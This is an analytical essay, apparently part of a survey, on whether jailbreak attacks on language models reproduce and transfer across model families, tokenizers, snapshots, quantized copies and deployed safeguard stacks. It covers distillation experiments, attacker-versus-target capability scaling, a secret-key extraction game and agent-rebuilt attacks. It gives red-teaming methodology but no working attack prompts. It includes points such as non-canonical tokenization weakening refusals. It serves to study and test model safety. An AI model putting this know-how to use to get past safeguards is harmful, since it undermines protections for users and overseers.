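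Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. The 2026 conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that role-play attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit what the models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of single models. Another, simpler reason may be that some models can't decode the cipher. Angell's talk included a model that half understood a scrambled request and gave an answer useless to an attacker. A judge would rightly score this as a failed attack, but it isn't evidence that the model's safety training held.

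A listener at the talk raised the more basic objection that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet behave quite differently when asked for something harmful. Angell accepted that one could construct such counter-examples. None appeared among the 20 models, but all of these had gone through safety training. Llama 2 and Vicuna may be a real counter-example, since they share a base model and Nguyen and colleagues measured very different success rates on them.

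All 20 are also text-only models of one general design. Angell and colleagues list mixture-of-experts models among those still to be tested. These models use only part of the network for each piece of text, and many of the larger open models are now of this type. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a related idea to 79 models from 24 providers, using results on models already tested to predict how susceptible others are.

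### Training one model on another's harmless answers

A correlation across pairs can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity deliberately. They took a model (the student) and fine-tuned it on the answers that a model from another family (the teacher) had given to 52,000 harmless instructions. This is a form of distillation. They did it with three pairs:

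| Teacher | Student |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

They mixed in about 5,000 of the student's own refusals, because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone tends to weaken a model's safety training. The student's training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The experiment is similar to one that Zou and colleagues had proposed for Claude and GPT-4, but it used open models as teachers.

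Similarity rose early in training in all three pairs and then levelled off. The largest rise was from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained between 0.10 and 0.12. Some of the rise may be specific to the prompts, since the 10,000 used to measure similarity appear to be among the 52,000 the student trained on. Distilling one Llama model into another barely changed their similarity, probably because smaller models in a family have often already learned from the larger ones or from the same data.

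Transfer from student to teacher also rose. The team first took the prompts from the fixed set of 10,329 that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose in all three pairs, whatever threshold they used for "strong". The teacher and the prompts had not changed, so the average rose because different prompts were now strong on the student. After the training, these were more often prompts that also worked on the teacher.

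The role-play attack gives an idea of how this happens. It worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B at first, and much less well after Qwen had trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The attack then dropped out of the prompts that were strong on the student but failed on the teacher, which raises the average. (Angell presented it as an interesting single case, on the attack with the widest gap between models, and warned against drawing large conclusions from it.)

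For the second test, the team searched for new adversarial strings on each student before and after training, using a method that builds on the 2023 search. In all three pairs, the strings found after training worked better on the teacher. This is stronger evidence that similarity causes transfer, because the strings were different. The relative gains were largest for the two bigger students, but their strings' average scores on the teacher stayed low, at about a quarter or less. Angell and colleagues note that they tried only three pairs, one training recipe and one kind of search. Training a student on answers from an unrelated third model would also help show how much of the gain depends on learning from the teacher being attacked.

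If the result holds up, training data alone can make two families that share no weights less independent, even when that data contains nothing harmful. Such links already exist. DeepSeek, for example, has published Qwen and Llama models that it fine-tuned on the outputs of its own model R1. These belong to two families by lineage, but if an attack works on both, their common teacher is one possible reason. The second success is therefore weaker evidence than success on a model without that link. Testers will often be unable to rule out such a link, because developers rarely disclose every model whose outputs they trained on.

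Even the pair that changed most still differed in about four neighbours out of ten, so a distilled student is a weaker second test but still has some value.

### Families that differ in capability

Two families with no such link may still differ in capability, which also seems to affect attack success. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 language models that wrote jailbreak prompts and revised them after seeing the target's answers. The team had first removed the attackers' refusal training so that they would take part.

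The 29 targets included open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and closed ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each attacker wrote fresh prompts for each target, so these were method re-runs, whereas Angell and colleagues used fixed prompts. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, and the team kept the highest ASR that any of four attack methods reached for each attacker-target pair. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro score, which comes from a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

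Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was more capable and less often when the target was more capable. The strongest attacker scored about 0.62 on the exam. The highest ASR declined gradually as targets' scores approached that level and fell steeply for targets that scored above it.

Panfilov and colleagues also modelled each target separately. They converted success rates and exam scores with the logit function, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. They then fitted a straight line relating success to the gap between attacker and target. The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. Success is high when the attacker is well ahead, drops fastest somewhere in the middle, and flattens near zero when the attacker is far behind.

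Three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were far more resistant than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out when fitting the curve for vulnerability across targets. They attributed the resistance to heavy safety training. Later Llama models did not show the same resistance, so the relation between capability and resistance can change between releases in the same family.

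It is also unclear whether capability protects the stronger targets. Newer models tend to be more capable, but they may also have had better safety training, and developers don't publish how much effort they put into that training. Panfilov and colleagues used the exam score as a stand-in for a target's defences partly for this reason, and they are cautious about comparing families. They fitted one curve per family and used each curve to predict results on other models. The Qwen curve predicted best and came close to the results on closed models from Google and OpenAI.

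A tester who picks a second family of very different capability changes two things at once. Suppose an attacker that scores 0.5 on the exam succeeds on 80% of requests against a Qwen model that scores 0.4, and on 20% against another developer's model that scores 0.8. The family has changed, but the attacker has also gone from more capable than its target to less capable, and either change could explain the drop. One reason to choose a target from the second family with a score near 0.4 is that it would keep the capability gap about the same.

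Much weaker targets can also look resistant because they lack capability. Panfilov and colleagues note from earlier work that weak models often fail to produce a useful harmful answer, so a judge that requires one will give them a low ASR.

The curves describe attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. A fixed string or template has no exam score, so there is no gap to calculate, and the study doesn't directly estimate how well such an attack would work against a more capable target.

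## Tokenizers: when two models read the same text differently

Different model families often use different tokenizers. A tokenizer splits text into units called tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model receives only these numbers, so the same prompt may reach two models as different sequences. This could be one reason some jailbreaks fail to transfer.

### How a tokenizer cuts text

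Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large body of text into bytes (a plain English letter is one byte). It joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, adds that unit to the vocabulary, and repeats. The tokenizer then splits any new text into bytes and applies the same joins in the same order. Common words usually end up as one token and rare ones as several. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "the" and the space before it as one token, number 262, but splits "Tokenization" into two, numbers 30,642 and 1,634, in an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025).

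Two tokenizers split the same text differently mainly because they were trained on different text. Suppose "nowhere" is too rare to get its own token. A tokenizer trained on text where "now" and "here" are very common may split it as now|here, while one trained on text with more of "no" and "where" may split it as no|where.

Developers also add their own rules for splitting text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 tokenizers, with vocabularies from 259 entries to more than 256,000. GPT-4's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7, while Gemma 2's splits every number into single digits.

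The forum post *SmartyHeaderCode* gives a harmless example of an odd string, the name of a Reddit user:

| Tokenizer | SolidGoldMagikarp becomes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | SolidGoldMagikarp | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Solid, Gold, Mag, ik, arp | 5 |

GPT-2 and GPT-3 behaved strangely when a prompt contained this name, probably because it was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the models, so they never learned what its number meant. GPT-4 handles the name without trouble, since all five pieces are common. GPT-4 is also a much better model, which could explain the improvement, but it still failed on another user name, davidjl, which has its own number in both tokenizers. When asked to repeat it, GPT-4 wrote things like "jndl", according to Willison's (2026) weblog on language models. The fault disappeared with GPT-4 only for the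 name that the new tokenizer cuts differently. This is good evidence that some behaviour depends on exact tokens, although it concerns repeating a word and not refusing a request.

### The round trip

A vocabulary usually allows more than one token sequence for the same text. In Qwen 2.5's vocabulary, "The" is a single token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. The tokenizer always chooses the same sequence for a given text, which researchers call the canonical one. A model that writes text one token at a time is free to produce "T" and then "he". The reader sees "The", and a tokenizer that reads this text back in gives the single token. In symbols, with *t* for a token sequence,

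encode(decode(*t*)) ≠ *t* for some sequences *t*

even when both sides stand for exactly the same text and the same tokenizer did all the work.

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary output. They had three Qwen models and one Llama model answer arithmetic and maths problems, turned the answers into text and tokenized it again with the same tokenizer. Up to 5.2% of a model's answers came back as a different token sequence, but at most 0.08% of the tokens changed. Most of the changes joined tokens that the model had produced separately. Others only moved a boundary, as when H|AVING became HAV|ING.

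This problem may affect jailbreak strings more than ordinary answers. A search program that swaps tokens one by one can easily arrive at a sequence that no tokenizer would produce. If its developers score that sequence but publish only the text, anyone who pastes the text into the same model is testing a different sequence. A reproduction could then fail on the original target even if the tester made no mistake. Testers could rule this out by tokenizing the published string and comparing token IDs, but only if the developers had published the original IDs.

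### What should survive a different cut

Suppose a string has 20 tokens and works only if the target receives all of them unchanged. If each token independently has a 90% chance of surviving the move to another tokenizer, the whole string has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of surviving. Attacks that depend on an exact token sequence should therefore transfer poorly between tokenizers. Tokenization should matter much less for attacks that work through meaning, such as role play or persuasive argument, as long as the model understands the text however the tokenizer splits it.

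Models mostly respond similarly to the same text however it is split into tokens. *Broken Tokens?* tested models on ordinary tasks with unusual tokenizations and found them largely robust, though less so the further the tokenization was from the canonical one. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) states the ideal as *f*(*t*₁) ≈ *f*(*t*₂), where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are two tokenizations of the same text and *f* is the model's output. As its title indicates, models come closer to this ideal in some languages than in others.

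A model's refusals may be less robust to changes in tokenization than its understanding of the text. Dong and Qin cite earlier work in which a model refused an unsafe request in its canonical tokenization but answered the same text when it was split into different tokens. Safety training evidently doesn't always carry over to token sequences the model has rarely seen. A different tokenization may therefore break a jailbreak string that relied on exact tokens, or help it succeed by weakening the refusal.

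The transfer results for the 2023 strings only partly fit the idea of fragile sequences. Strings found on Vicuna had no effect on Llama 2, which uses the same tokenizer, but worked on MPT, which uses a different one. A shared tokenizer was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for transfer in this case.

### The chat template is something else

Vicuna and Llama 2 share a tokenizer but use different chat templates. A chat template wraps each turn of a conversation in markers that show where the user's text begins and where the assistant's answer should start. Developers choose their own markers, and many give them reserved numbers in the vocabulary. In Microsoft's Phi-3, for example, the marker that opens the assistant's turn is a single token, number 32,001. Willison shows that the same characters become six ordinary tokens if the software treats them as plain text.

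A tester who runs open models has to apply the right chat template to each. Developers do safety training with the template in place, so a model that receives the wrong markers, or none, may refuse more or less often than it would with the right ones. The tester could then mistake a fault in the test for a difference between models. With a closed model, the provider applies the template, and the tester usually can't see it.

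Template errors also tend to change the text. Applying a template to a conversation a second time changed the text in four of the six cases that Dong and Qin constructed. Studying the effect of tokenization alone therefore requires keeping the template fixed. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does this by changing only how the task text is split into tokens.

### Vocabulary overlap and token consistency

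Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, compared six tokenizers and found that, on average, 49.0% of the tokens in one vocabulary also exist in another. They also measured token consistency, the share of tokens in their adversarial strings that stay the same when a different model's tokenizer splits the text. It was 84.0% for strings found on several models at once and 81.1% for strings found on a single model. Strings found on several models generally transferred better, which Nurlanov et al. attribute mainly to searching across tokenizers.

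I would not put much weight on these figures as support for that conclusion.

The 49.0% and 84.0% figures measure different things. Vocabulary overlap counts every entry equally, including thousands of rare words and pieces of other scripts, while a short string may use mostly common pieces. Overlap also depends on the direction of comparison. Gemini's much larger vocabulary contains 85% of Llama 2's tokens, but Llama 2's contains only 9% of Gemini's. The paper has no consistency figure for ordinary English text, which might well reach 84% too.

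The three-point gap between the two kinds of string comes mostly from the tokenizer of the Chinese model Baichuan2. The averages are 74.4% and 67.4% over the pairs that include it, and 88.9% and 87.9% over all other pairs. Baichuan2 was neither a source nor a target in the paper's transfer tests, so its tokenizer can't explain why some strings transferred better than others.

The transfer results themselves are harder still to reconcile with the explanation. These are the success rates for two groups of source models, in per cent, with up to 20 strings tried per request:

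| Strings found on | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokenizer, so every string is split into the same tokens for both. Yet the strings in the first row succeeded on about seven times as many requests on GPT-3.5 as on GPT-4, so something other than the tokenizer must account for the difference. Changing the source models raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0%, which Nurlanov and colleagues attribute to tokenizer diversity, but it also lowered the rate on GPT-3.5 by about 22 percentage points. The published percentages all fit a set of 41 requests. If that was the size of the set, the rise on GPT-4 was from five requests to nine and could easily be chance.

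Tokenizers may still matter. Adding a source model with a new tokenizer also introduces different training, and the strings may have improved for either reason.

### What changes along with the tokenizer

The same problem affects any test on a second family. A tester who moves from Llama 3 to Qwen 3 changes the tokenizer, but also the training data, the safety training and the chat template. If the attack fails, the tokenizer is only one possible cause. Altıntaş and colleagues make this point about ordinary performance, where comparing the finished Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models would not isolate the effect of their tokenizers because the models also differ in data, training time and architecture.

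Nor does a new family guarantee a new tokenizer. Meta reused GPT-2's for its OPT models, and MPT and Pythia both took theirs from a third model, GPT-NeoX. By Nurlanov and colleagues' count, 99% of GPT-4's vocabulary also exists in Qwen's and practically all of it in Llama 3's, whereas only 12% of Llama 3's exists in Llama 2's. On this measure, Llama 3 is closer to GPT-4 than to its own predecessor. (Developers also change tokenizers between versions of a closed model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7.)

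To isolate the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters that differ only in which existing tokenizer they use. The architecture, the data and the training budget were the same, and tokens that appear in several vocabularies started with the same values. The team then asked simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, first in clean form and then with changes such as typos, missing accents or decorative characters, and measured

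relative drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on changed questions) / accuracy on clean questions

The average drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the tokenizer. Thirteen of the 14 tokenizers had drops between 0.22 and 0.27, so the choice among them made little difference overall. The exception, TokenMonster, also had the lowest accuracy on the clean questions. Differences could be much larger on some kinds of text. Most models lost more than half of their accuracy on text with decorative characters, but the model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11%, because that tokenizer first converts such characters into plain ones.

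The comparison is imperfect because the same number of tokens covers different amounts of text, from 100 to 477 gigabytes in this study. As a check, the team trained four models on equal amounts of text and saw the same pattern. The tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, so the study can show that the choice of tokenizer matters but not always which feature is responsible.

TokSuite doesn't test refusals. Its models are base models without safety training, and they only choose between given answers. Its results make it plausible that a tokenizer alone could change how a model responds to an oddly written prompt, but they don't show whether this affects jailbreaks.

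### An experiment that would separate the causes

A suitable experiment would extend this design. Researchers could take four tokenizers and train three models with each, using different random starting values, for 12 models in all. Every model would get the same safety training and the same template, and the researchers would check that all 12 refuse plain harmful requests about equally often. They would then search for strings on each model and test them, unchanged, on the other 11. Two of those share the source model's tokenizer and nine do not, which gives

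tokenizer effect = ASR on targets with the same tokenizer − ASR on targets with another tokenizer

If the tokenizer matters because searched strings depend on exact token sequences, this difference should be large for those strings and close to zero for attacks in ordinary language. If the strings fail even on the two models with the same tokenizer, something other than the tokenizer is the main obstacle. The test needs three models per tokenizer because a single pair could differ by chance.

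Each TokSuite model took three to five days to train on a machine with eight graphics processors, so 12 of them would take 36 to 60 machine-days. Safety training and the searches would add to that. The harder problem is that models of one billion parameters may be too small for preference optimisation to work properly, as Meade and colleagues suspected of their slightly larger model.

A smaller experiment needs only one existing model. Researchers would give it the same adversarial string, tokenized in the original way and in several others, and keep the template fixed so that only the token sequence changes. A sharp drop in the success rate under the other tokenizations would show that the string depends on exact tokens. For comparison, they would have to vary the tokenization of the plain requests and some ordinary-language attacks in the same ways, because an unusual tokenization can itself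 make the model less likely to refuse. The result would still only approximate a real transfer test, in which the second model receives the string in its own standard tokenization.

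## Snapshots and quantization: when one model name covers several targets

Two tests run under the same model name can have different targets if they use different snapshots or levels of quantization. A jailbreak may then fail to replicate because the target changed, even though the original result was sound.

### One secret key, ten snapshots

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, measured such differences with a game in which they put a secret key in the model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and then tried to extract it. An attack succeeded if the response contained the key. They report 1,000 attempts on each model, spread evenly over 16 types of attack that included adversarial strings and jailbreaks. They varied the system prompts at random and kept the temperature low.

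A program can check for the key, so the test avoids most of the trouble with judges. However, it isn't a test of eliciting harmful content. The key is harmless, so the model doesn't have to recognise a dangerous request, only to put the operator's instruction above the user's. A model could be good at one and bad at the other. These are the success rates for OpenAI's models:

| Name | Snapshots, oldest first | ASR, in per cent |
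|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1106, 0125 | 4.63, 16.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0314, 0613 | 9.56, 8.05 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1106, 0125, 2024-04-09 | 1.81, 2.13, 2.31 |
| GPT-4o | 2024-05-13, 2024-08-06, 2024-11-20 | 1.01, 0.10, 0.20 |

The two GPT-3.5 snapshots differ more in how well they resist these attacks than GPT-4 and GPT-4o do. The older snapshot resists them better than GPT-4 and the newer one resists them worse, so a tester's conclusion about how GPT-3.5 compares with GPT-4 would depend on which snapshot they used. An attack that fails on an old snapshot may also work on its successor.

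The usual calculation for the GPT-3.5 difference is

difference = 16.11 − 4.63 = 11.48 points

standard error = √(0.1611 × 0.8389 / 1,000 + 0.0463 × 0.9537 / 1,000) ≈ 1.34 points

95% interval = 11.48 ± 1.96 × 1.34, or about 8.9 to 14.1 points

This treats the 1,000 attempts as independent, but they come from only 16 types of attack, with about 62 attempts each, and attempts of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. The difference is about 115 successes, which could all come from two attack types that nearly always failed on the old snapshot and nearly always worked on the new one.

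One can allow for this by calculating the difference for each type and basing the interval on the 16 results. If all 16 types contributed equally to the difference, the interval would hardly change. If two types accounted for all of it, the interval would run from about −5 to 28 points, and another selection of attacks might show no difference. We can't tell from the published totals which case applies. The narrow interval is fair for these 16 types but too narrow for a claim about attacks in general.

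Evertz and colleagues call the differences under the other names smaller but still notable. That seems generous for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, where even the simple calculation can't rule out chance. The GPT-4o figures correspond to about ten, one and two successes. So only the GPT-3.5 results are clear evidence that snapshots matter in this game.

In a second experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate speech detection method whose paper named its model only as "GPT-4". The three versions they tried detected 82.05%, 41.03% and 61.54% of hateful posts, though one was GPT-4.1, arguably a different model rather than a snapshot of GPT-4. Many jailbreak studies use a model as the judge. If a study doesn't name the judge's snapshot, a replication could use a different one and get a different ASR even with the same target.

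### The same model at 4 bits

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of only 16 levels, normally with a scaling factor shared by a small block of weights. This shrinks a seven-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to about four, small enough for an ordinary computer. Rounding the weights changes the model's behaviour slightly, and it may weaken the effects of safety training more than it weakens other abilities.

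Evertz and colleagues ran the secret-key game on three open models at up to seven levels of precision. They took copies from two sources: Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own library, and TheBloke, an account that publishes quantized models on the hosting site Hugging Face. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Model and source | Unquantized | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
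|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 6.14 | 5.73 | 6.64 | 6.04 | 4.02 | 8.05 | 1.61 |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 11.22 | 6.64 | 7.24 | 25.51 | 29.59 | 17.35 | 13.88 |
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 18.21 | 14.29 | 15.69 | 18.61 | 15.49 | 40.95 | 69.52 |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 19.39 | 63.27 | 61.22 | 62.24 | 58.16 | 70.41 | 67.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 21.18 | 10.04 | 11.35 | 18.37 | 16.87 | 22.59 | 32.33 |

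Attacks succeeded 4.02% of the time on one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B and 29.59% of the time on another, so the label "Llama 2 7B, 4-bit" is not enough to identify which copy was tested.

Some of these figures may rest on far fewer than 1,000 attempts. The 29.59% figure equals 29 out of 98, and three more of the Llama 2 figures and all the CodeLlama figures for TheBloke's copies also correspond to whole numbers out of 98. If the 4-bit figure comes from 98 attempts, the simple interval for the difference between the two copies is about 16 to 35 points, which is wide but still far from zero. The difference between the unquantized copies of Llama 2 could then easily be chance.

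The effect of precision isn't monotonic. Evertz and colleagues observe that models seem more vulnerable at 2 and 3 bits, which is true of Llama 3.1 and Ollama's CodeLlama. But Ollama's Llama 2 revealed the key least often at 2 bits, perhaps because the coarse rounding had damaged its ability to produce a useful answer. Llama 3.1 did better at 8 bits than with no quantization. Researchers therefore can't adjust a result at one precision by a fixed amount to estimate the result at another.

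Precision is probably not the whole cause either. Rounding to 8 bits is mild, yet the two 8-bit copies of CodeLlama differ by 49 points. The copies may have come with different chat templates or default settings, or their publishers may have rounded the weights in different ways. Separating these explanations would require running both sets of files in the same software with the same template.

The team calls its results "illustrative lower bounds". They are good illustrations, but they don't establish lower bounds for other models or attacks. They show that versions can differ this much, but not how often they do.

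### What 72 papers left out

Most published studies don't say which version they tested. Fifteen researchers reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two of them judged each paper independently, then resolved any disagreements. They found that 73.6% of the papers gave too little detail to identify the models, and another 12.5% gave enough detail to identify only some of them. None of these papers discussed the problem.

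One missing detail, such as an open model's quantization level, was enough to count against a paper, so some of these papers may have come close to identifying their targets. About half of the 72 also used models as tools, for example to find bugs in software, so the survey doesn't show how common the problem is in jailbreak research.

The reviewers found that 47.2% of the papers extended their conclusions to untested models. This affected the whole paper in 14 cases and part of it in 19, and they marked one more as likely. The partial cases include vague wording, such as a statement about "LLMs" that rests on a few of them. Reviewers agreed less on this question than on missing model details (Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 against 0.69), so the 47.2% is a rougher figure than the 73.6%.

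### A model and the system around it

The exact weights only partly describe a commercial target. The provider may add a system prompt, filters that block some requests or answers, and rules that send certain requests to another model. An attack has to get past all of them, so its ASR measures the whole system.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. A jailbreak that worked on both would therefore have worked on one model under two sets of safeguards, and would count as covering only one family. A difference in results between the two would show the effect of the safeguards.

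For cybersecurity, a small detector reads Fable 5.1's internal activations on every request and passes suspicious traffic to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic says this is why Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

Suppose a share *p* of the attack prompts gets past such a filter. The main model complies with a share *c* of those, and the fallback model with a share *f* of the rest. Then

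ASR of the system = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

In an invented example, 5% of prompts reach the main model, which complies with 40% of them, and the rest go to the fallback model, which complies with 10%. The ASR is 2% + 9.5% = 11.5%, and most of the successes come from the fallback model. A tester who attributed the 11.5% to the main model would badly underestimate its 40% compliance rate.

The system prompt can matter as much as a change of model. Anthropic sent plain harmful requests to several models in two settings, through the developer interface (API) with no system prompt and on its chat site with one. Neither included the extra production safeguards:

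| Model | Harmful responses, API | Harmful responses, chat site |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |

Fable 5.1 did worse than the other model in one setting and better in the second. The developer was testing its own products and used no jailbreaks, but these tests directly concern harmful requests, unlike the secret-key game.

The company that hosts a model can also add its own layer, such as a content filter. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), Microsoft's Azure service filters content around OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. A tester who repeats an attack on a different host has therefore changed the target, even if the model name is the same.

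### Changes without notice

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour but isn't publicly disclosed. They checked what nine developers and seven hosting companies disclose. All nine developers offered some kind of versioned name, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. The name alone could therefore refer to any of the ten, but DeepSeek recorded them in its release notes, so readers could work out the version if a tester also gave the date.

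No developer gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. A dated model name in the response is only the provider's claim. Among the hosts, only Together AI disclosed the quantization of its models, so two hosts can serve the same open model at different precisions without a tester knowing. One person did the scoring, and some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. Because the study measures disclosure, it can't show how often undisclosed changes happen.

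There is little direct evidence that models change silently under a dated snapshot name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports eight runs on one dated GPT-4o snapshot in May 2026 and eight more in June, using the same protocol. The quantity it measured averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but eight zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, such as a failure to read a changed response format. The study also didn't involve jailbreaks.

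*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests a similar change may explain why code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. Random sampling could easily produce the same difference.

Open models can also change under the same name. Microsoft updated Phi-3 Mini on Hugging Face in 2024, but it published scores for both versions, and the site keeps a history that lets anyone recover the old files. This makes the change much less of a problem for later testers.

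### Targets that no longer exist

Providers also withdraw old snapshots. Evertz and colleagues tested the ten OpenAI snapshots in July 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives shutdown dates between 26 March and 23 October 2026 for eight of them, and a later version of the list gives 14 January 2027 for the other two. All ten will therefore have left the standard API within 18 months of the test. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, but preview versions may get only two weeks. It may sell some customers continued access after a shutdown.

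Another host may retire a model earlier or later than its developer does. A 2025 version of Microsoft's *model retirements* page listed 11 November 2025 as the Azure retirement date for both GPT-3.5 snapshots, less than four months after the test and long before OpenAI's own dates. Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own API. A tester can sometimes use a host that keeps the model longer for a late reproduction, if its filters and settings are similar enough.

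A retired model name may continue to work. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* says that existing workflows on its automation platform may still display the old GPT-4 names while GPT-4.1 answers the requests. A tester who repeated an attack there could attribute the result to a GPT-4 snapshot when GPT-4.1 had answered every prompt.

Once the original target is gone, nobody can reproduce the result. A later team can only test whether the attack transfers to a newer model or re-run the method on that model. If the attack fails there, the team can't go back to the original target to check whether the first result was sound.

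Open weights avoid this problem for the target model, but not always for the judge. Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models, which anyone with the files can still run, but scored the responses with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI also lists for shutdown on 14 January 2027. After that date, another team could generate new responses from the same 20 models but would probably need a different judge.

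## Thirty published attacks rebuilt and run on ten models

Testers can avoid the problem of lost targets by rebuilding an attack while its original target is still running. A team from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University did this for 30 published jailbreaks in *Jailbreak Foundry*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. They ran each rebuilt attack in its original setting, then ran all 30 on the same ten targets. This lets readers compare how well published figures reproduce with how well they hold up on other models.

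### How software agents rebuilt the attacks

The team used AI agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code, to rebuild the attacks. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan listing the attack's steps, prompts and settings. A second agent wrote the code. A third compared the code with the plan, without running it, and sent back corrections. The second and third agents repeated this for a limited number of rounds, then the code went to testing even if it still had faults. Rebuilding an attack took 28.2 minutes on average.

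For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original researchers' code. For the other eight they had only the paper.

The team then ran each attack against one target from its own paper, with matching requests and settings and, where practical, the same judge. GPT-4o replaced the judges the team could not use, including the human judges of three papers. A change of judge can shift an ASR by itself. The targets were OpenAI models for 29 of the 30 attacks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other. The results table identifies the OpenAI models only by general names, such as "GPT-4" or "GPT-4o", so some tests may have used a different snapshot from the original.

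### A mean difference near zero

The rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 points above the published ASRs on average, but this is an average of signed differences, so overshoots and shortfalls cancel. The largest overshoot was 20 points and the largest shortfall was 16, and these two differences average only +2.

The rebuilt attacks' rates differed from the published rates by an average of 5.9 points, ignoring direction. (The average is 5.7 using the differences printed in the paper, but three of those don't match its own columns of results.) Eighteen rebuilds came within five points of the published figure, six were off by five to ten, and six by more than ten. The lay summary says the rebuilt attacks "usually" matched the published rates, which seems fair.

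Some of these misses are probably due to chance. The software page for *Jailbreak Foundry* uses 50 requests in its example of a full comparison. If the reported tests were about that size, sampling error alone would produce an average miss of roughly 3.5 to 5 points, depending on how many requests the original papers used. In that case, even a miss of more than ten points on a single attack would be weak evidence of a real difference.

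The direction of the misses is more informative. Grouping the 30 results in two ways gives these averages:

| Group | Attacks | Mean difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Published ASR of 90% or more | 15 | −3.2 |
| Published ASR below 90% | 15 | +3.7 |
| Original code available | 22 | +2.0 |
| Paper only | 8 | −4.5 |

The first split would be expected if the highest published figures were partly luck. ASR also cannot exceed 100%, so a rebuild of an attack with a published ASR of 96% can score at most four points too high. The second split suggests that papers leave out details an attack needs, but one group has only eight attacks, so the difference could be chance. Either way, the overall mean is close to zero because groups with opposite errors happen to balance.

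### Repairs in one direction

The procedure also raised the mean. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published ASR, another agent looked for the reason and patched the code once. The team kept the patched version only if it scored at least as high as the first. Attacks that scored more than ten points above the published ASR got no such check.

Six attacks went through the extra round, and their mean shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Spread over all 30 attacks, this raised the mean by

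6 × (16.2 − 7.6) / 30 ≈ 1.7 points

Without the extra round, the mean difference would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. (The final results in the main table imply a slightly larger repair and a mean nearer −1.8.) Four other attacks overshot by more than ten points each, with an average of 16. If a similar check had halved those overshoots and the repairs to the other six had been kept, the mean would have been about −0.8.

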